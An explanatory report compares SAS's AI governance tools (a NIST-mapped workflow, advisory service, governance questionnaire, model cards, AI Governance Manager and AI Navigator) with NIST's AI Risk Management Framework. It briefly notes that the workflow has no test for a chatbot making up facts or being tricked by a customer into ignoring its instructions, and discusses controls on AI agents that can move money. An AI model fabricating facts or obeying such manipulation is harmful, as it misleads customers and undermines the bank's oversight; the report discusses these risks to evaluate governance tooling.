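The workflow fits generative models badly. Suppose the bank uses another company's language model to answer customers' questions. The bank didn't train the model, so it can't say much about the limitations of the training data. The answers are text, so there is no average prediction to compare between groups. Several of the explainability tools SAS names measure how each input changes a prediction, which does little to explain why a chatbot made up a fee. The team could still use the steps that cover the model's purpose, users, feedback, privacy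 and legal risks, including the risk of infringing others' intellectual property.

The three phases include no step for testing whether a model makes up facts or whether a customer can trick it into ignoring its instructions. The Playbook's date only partly explains this, because NIST suggests red-teaming under Measure 2.7, on security, and SAS cites nothing from that subcategory in these phases.

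AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision. If an agent can change customer records or move money, the bank needs to document what it has permission to do, who can stop it, and how staff can reverse its actions. The closest task in the SAS workflow is step 2.3.2, where the model engineer lists the system's external connections, but a reviewer can't tell from that list which actions the agent may take through them.

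NIST is still working on the problem too. At a conference in May 2026, NIST's Stevie Bergman said the agency needed to work out how to help organisations evaluate the systems they adopt, as GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports. SAS could add steps from the Generative AI Profile now, without waiting for NIST to finish.

### Updates and outside use

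There is no sign that SAS has done so. SAS still says the document is based on the October 2023 Playbook, and does not seem to have announced a version later than 1.0. It invites outsiders to propose changes, and says improvements to the document can lead to requests to change the workflow.

There is little evidence that organisations outside SAS have used the workflow. The launch announcement quotes a customer, the Polish insurer PZU, about its conversations with SAS's advisers, but not about the workflow. The download was probably in SAS's *Model Management Resources for Open-Source Models* (2020), a GitHub collection that had 16 stars (users' bookmarks) and 23 forks in April 2025. Those figures cover the whole collection, most of which is unrelated to NIST. Banks and insurers rarely publish their internal model documentation, so some may use the workflow without outsiders knowing. But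 no organisation appears to have said publicly that it took a model through all eight phases, or that doing so changed a decision.

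## Do SAS's advisory services and products follow the framework?

SAS describes only the workflow as "mapped to" the AI RMF. It also offers customers a self-assessment, model cards, two governance products and advice on AI governance. These overlap with the framework in many places, but SAS doesn't seem to have said publicly that it based any of them on NIST's text.

### AI Governance Advisory

PZU's conversations with SAS's advisers were part of AI Governance Advisory, a service for existing customers. SAS launched it on April 17, 2024, in the same announcement as the workflow. An engagement starts with a short meeting about what AI governance means for the customer's organisation. According to SAS's *Strengthen the integrity of your decisions with AI governance solutions*, the service is free, and the advisers identify gaps, recommend actions and help carry them out.

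SAS hired Steven Tiell, who had led the data ethics practice at the consulting firm Accenture, as its global head of AI governance. He still ran the advisory service in May 2025.

SAS piloted the service before the launch and said customers had noted five benefits: higher productivity, more trust, an advantage in hiring and keeping staff, greater agility, and a stronger brand. SAS gave no figures and didn't say how many customers took part. Some of these benefits would take years to appear, so the customers may have been describing what they expected.

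PZU's chief data officer, Marek Wilczewski, claimed only that the conversations had helped the insurer consider hidden factors that could cause problems for customers and the business, and understand why AI projects need more perspectives. These lessons are sensible and fit the Map function well. But he didn't mention NIST or give an example of a model that PZU had changed.

SAS doesn't connect the advisory service to the AI RMF in the launch announcement or in later descriptions. SAS's *AI governance software you can trust* promises to align customers' projects with "regulatory and ethical standards" but doesn't name any. The advisers may still use the framework in practice, since anyone advising American companies on AI governance would probably know it.

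### The AI Governance Map

In May 2025 the advisory team released the AI Governance Map, which starts with an online questionnaire. SAS (2025) said respondents would receive a report on how mature their governance is in four domains (oversight, compliance, operations and culture), a comparison with industry peers, and an action plan. The recommendations come from a list of more than 700 possible actions, according to SAS's *AI governance*, the assessment's home page.

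The report can only be as accurate as the respondent's answers. SAS didn't explain in the announcement who the peers are or where their scores come from. If the peers also assessed themselves, a company that is honest about its weaknesses could rank below one that isn't. The assessment is also a way for SAS to find customers, and SAS tells respondents that it may use their data to follow up with them.

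The four domains seem to come from SAS's own organisation. SAS uses the same names in its internal governance approach, the QUAD. In July 2024, AI Magazine (2024) listed the parts of SAS's model as oversight, controls, platform and culture, with almost the same descriptions. SAS apparently renamed two of them before it released the Map.

SAS doesn't appear to have published a comparison between its domains and NIST's functions. A rough one would look like this:

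| SAS domain | What it covers | Closest part of the AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Policies, and guidance on developing, buying and deploying AI | Govern |
| Culture | Shared knowledge and consistent practices across teams | Govern |
| Operations | Designing and delivering AI systems, with governance in daily work | Parts of Map and Manage |
| Compliance | Monitoring, auditing and reducing risks before deployment | Measure and Manage, plus the legal parts of Govern |

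NIST's functions are mostly kinds of work that people do on a system's risks, while SAS's domains are closer to the parts of a company that share the work. The Map function fits SAS's four domains worst. It includes finding out whom a particular system could harm and deciding whether to build it, and none of the domains is mainly about that, though some of the 700 actions may cover it.

The Map and the advisory service are strongest on Govern, which the workflow mostly leaves out. A bank could use them to set company-wide policies and then use the workflow for each model. Using both would cover more of the AI RMF than using either alone, although SAS doesn't present them as two halves of the framework.

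SAS's *AI Governance*, an introductory guide for a general audience, also leaves the AI RMF out of its history of AI governance. That history covers European law, Singapore's framework, US executive orders and the work of the World Bank and the OECD. The omission is odd for a company that built a tool on the AI RMF, though SAS may have been writing mainly for readers outside the United States.

### Model cards

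Engineers at Google proposed model cards in 2018, and SAS added them to Viya in July 2024. SAS's *A Nutrition Label for AI Models* (2024) describes five sections:

- **Overview** summarises the model's health, so that a manager can see whether it is ready to deploy or needs work.
- **Model Usage** covers the intended use, expected benefits, uses that are out of scope, and limitations.
- **Data Summary** describes the training data, including how complete it is and whether it contains private information.
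- **Model Summary** gives the model's performance during development and, where available, fairness metrics.
- **Model Audit** tracks performance on newer data.

SAS says that most of the card fills in automatically and that building one takes five minutes. This is plausible for the performance charts, but other parts take more work. SAS's *Creating a Model Nutrition Label* explains that for models from Model Studio, a SAS tool that requires little or no coding, users must write the whole Model Usage section themselves. Fairness metrics appear only if the developer selected a variable to check for bias before running the modelling process. So if nobody at the bank selected the variable that separates groups A and B, the card would not show the 15-point gap.

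Users also have to set up Model Audit by scheduling the monitoring and supplying data on actual outcomes. Without outcome data, they get only metrics on data drift, meaning changes in the data the model receives. This matters for lending because a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

SAS doesn't match the fields to NIST's subcategories in these articles, but several of them correspond fairly well:

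| Model card field | How it gets filled in | Closest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | By hand | Map 1.1, on purpose and context |
| Limitations | By hand | Map 2.2, on the limits of what a system knows |
| Responsible party | By hand | Govern 2.1, on roles and responsibilities |
| Fairness metrics | Automatically, if the developer selected a variable | Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias |
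| Performance over time | Automatically, after someone sets up monitoring | Measure 2.4, on monitoring systems in use |

The automation mostly helps with Measure, while people still have to do the work for Map and Govern. A team could easily produce a card full of charts with no explanation of what the model is for.

The overview does make some gaps visible. It shows how complete the card is, and a box changes from "No" to "Yes" when someone documents the model's limitations. But SAS describes no check on what that person writes, so a vague sentence would probably be enough to change the box. The health ratings also need caution, because they depend on thresholds that users can change. A "pass" means little unless someone has reviewed the thresholds for that model, as SAS encourages users to do.

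The card's responsible party field names one person or group, which covers only a small part of Govern 2.1. The Govern questions in JD Supra's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* include one about the roles of everyone who designs, develops, deploys, assesses and monitors a system.

At first, SAS offered the card only for models that predict a number or a category. The July 2026 release added a lighter version for every model in SAS Model Manager, as SAS's *A Model Card for Every Model* explains. The lighter card has the overview, data and usage sections but lacks the standard performance metrics, although teams can add their own charts. For a language model, the card may therefore consist largely of what the team writes.

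The same release lets teams record whether a model is awaiting approval, approved, rejected or retired. It also lets them export the card from Viya, which helps when an auditor or regulator doesn't have access to the customer's software.

### AI Governance Manager and AI Navigator

AI Governance Manager is mainly for highly regulated organisations, such as banks, insurers and hospitals. Customers use it to keep an inventory of their AI systems, models and agents, assign each a risk level, manage approvals and monitor performance. It extends an older SAS product for managing the risks of conventional models.

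SAS lists separation of duties and independent validation among the product's features. In independent validation, reviewers can test a model against an alternative. These features address the workflow's lack of independent approval. SAS therefore supports NIST's advice on independent assessment better in this product, which it doesn't link to NIST, than in the workflow it mapped to the AI RMF. The customer still has to choose reviewers who are independent in practice.

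SAS says AI Governance Manager supports "regulatory readiness" and that organisations should evaluate their own obligations. It doesn't promise that the product will make a customer compliant. SAS was less careful in what seems to be an older product description, *Build trust and drive accountability in your AI systems*, which said SAS AI Governance would help customers "ensure compliance" with AI regulations around the world. It is unclear whether AI Governance Manager is the same product under a new name.

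AI Navigator is a simpler online service that customers can use without Viya. In April 2026, SAS planned to release it in the third quarter. SAS (2026) announced on October 5, just after the quarter ended, that the service was available. Customers get six months of free access.

The service gives an organisation one place to list its AI models and agents, including those it buys from other companies, and to record what it uses them for. This is close to Govern 1.6, which covers AI inventories. The service also suits the bank whose chatbot runs on another company's language model, a case the workflow handles badly. The bank could register both the chatbot and the underlying model, name an owner and record which policies apply. It would still need to test separately whether the chatbot makes up fees.

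Customers can check a use of AI against a law or standard by importing a "policy pack" of compliance guidelines, assessment questions and risk classifications. SAS's partners, including Asenion and the consulting firm Protiviti, supply the packs. Neither *SAS tames AI chaos* (Bannier, 2026) nor *SAS launches AI Navigator for enterprise governance* (Lagonsin, 2026) names the laws or standards that the packs cover, and SAS doesn't mention NIST in its description of the product. A pack for the AI RMF would be an obvious one to offer. If one exists, its accuracy would depend largely on the partner that supplies it.

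SAS has made conflicting claims about whether AI Navigator ensures compliance with the law. Before the release, SAS warned that information in the service "does not constitute legal advice or guarantee compliance". Three days after the release, SAS's German subsidiary claimed in *Powering AI Governance* (2026) that the platform ensures that uses of AI meet legal requirements. The warning is more believable, because a customer can answer every question in a policy pack and still break the law, for example if an answer is wrong or the pack is out of date.

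### What outsiders have found

The main outside assessment is a ranking by Chartis Research, a firm that studies risk technology. In March 2026, after reviewing 28 vendors, Chartis named SAS a category leader in AI governance and rated it best in class for model management and workflow. Mitchell (2026), in *Chartis names SAS a leader in AI governance solutions*, reports that Chartis also highlighted functions that map to AI risk frameworks and regulations. He doesn't say which frameworks, so this is weak evidence that SAS follows the NIST framework.

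Chartis's rankings of this type compare how complete vendors' products are and how well placed the vendors are in the market. They are useful to a bank drawing up a shortlist, because they show that a specialist thinks SAS has the features such a bank would want. But they don't show whether customers use those features, and even an excellent bias detector may rarely be turned on. The ranking also came out almost seven months before AI Navigator, so it is little evidence of how well that service works.

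Other outside praise is mostly about potential. In April 2024, before SAS had released its model cards, an analyst at the research firm IDC predicted that they "will be valuable". Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested AI Navigator early, and one of its doctors, Michel van Genderen, called the product "a promising foundation" for central governance. The hospital was not a fully independent tester, because it already worked with SAS on an AI ethics lab. Lagonsin quotes van Genderen but reports no test results.

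SAS also cites its own research with IDC, which found that organisations with strong practices for trustworthy AI were 15 times more likely to report strong returns on their AI investments. The organisations reported these financial returns themselves. The finding doesn't show that the practices caused the returns, since a well-run company with a large budget is likely to have both. It also doesn't compare SAS's customers with anyone else.

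None of this evidence measures whether the tools reduce harm. A good test would compare similar teams with and without the tools, and count outcomes such as how many creditworthy applicants each team's model rejects. SAS's announcements and product descriptions don't cite such a study. The tools plausibly prevent some harm, because a bank can't fix a model it has forgotten about or a gap it never measured. How much they prevent would depend heavily on what the bank does after it finds the problem.
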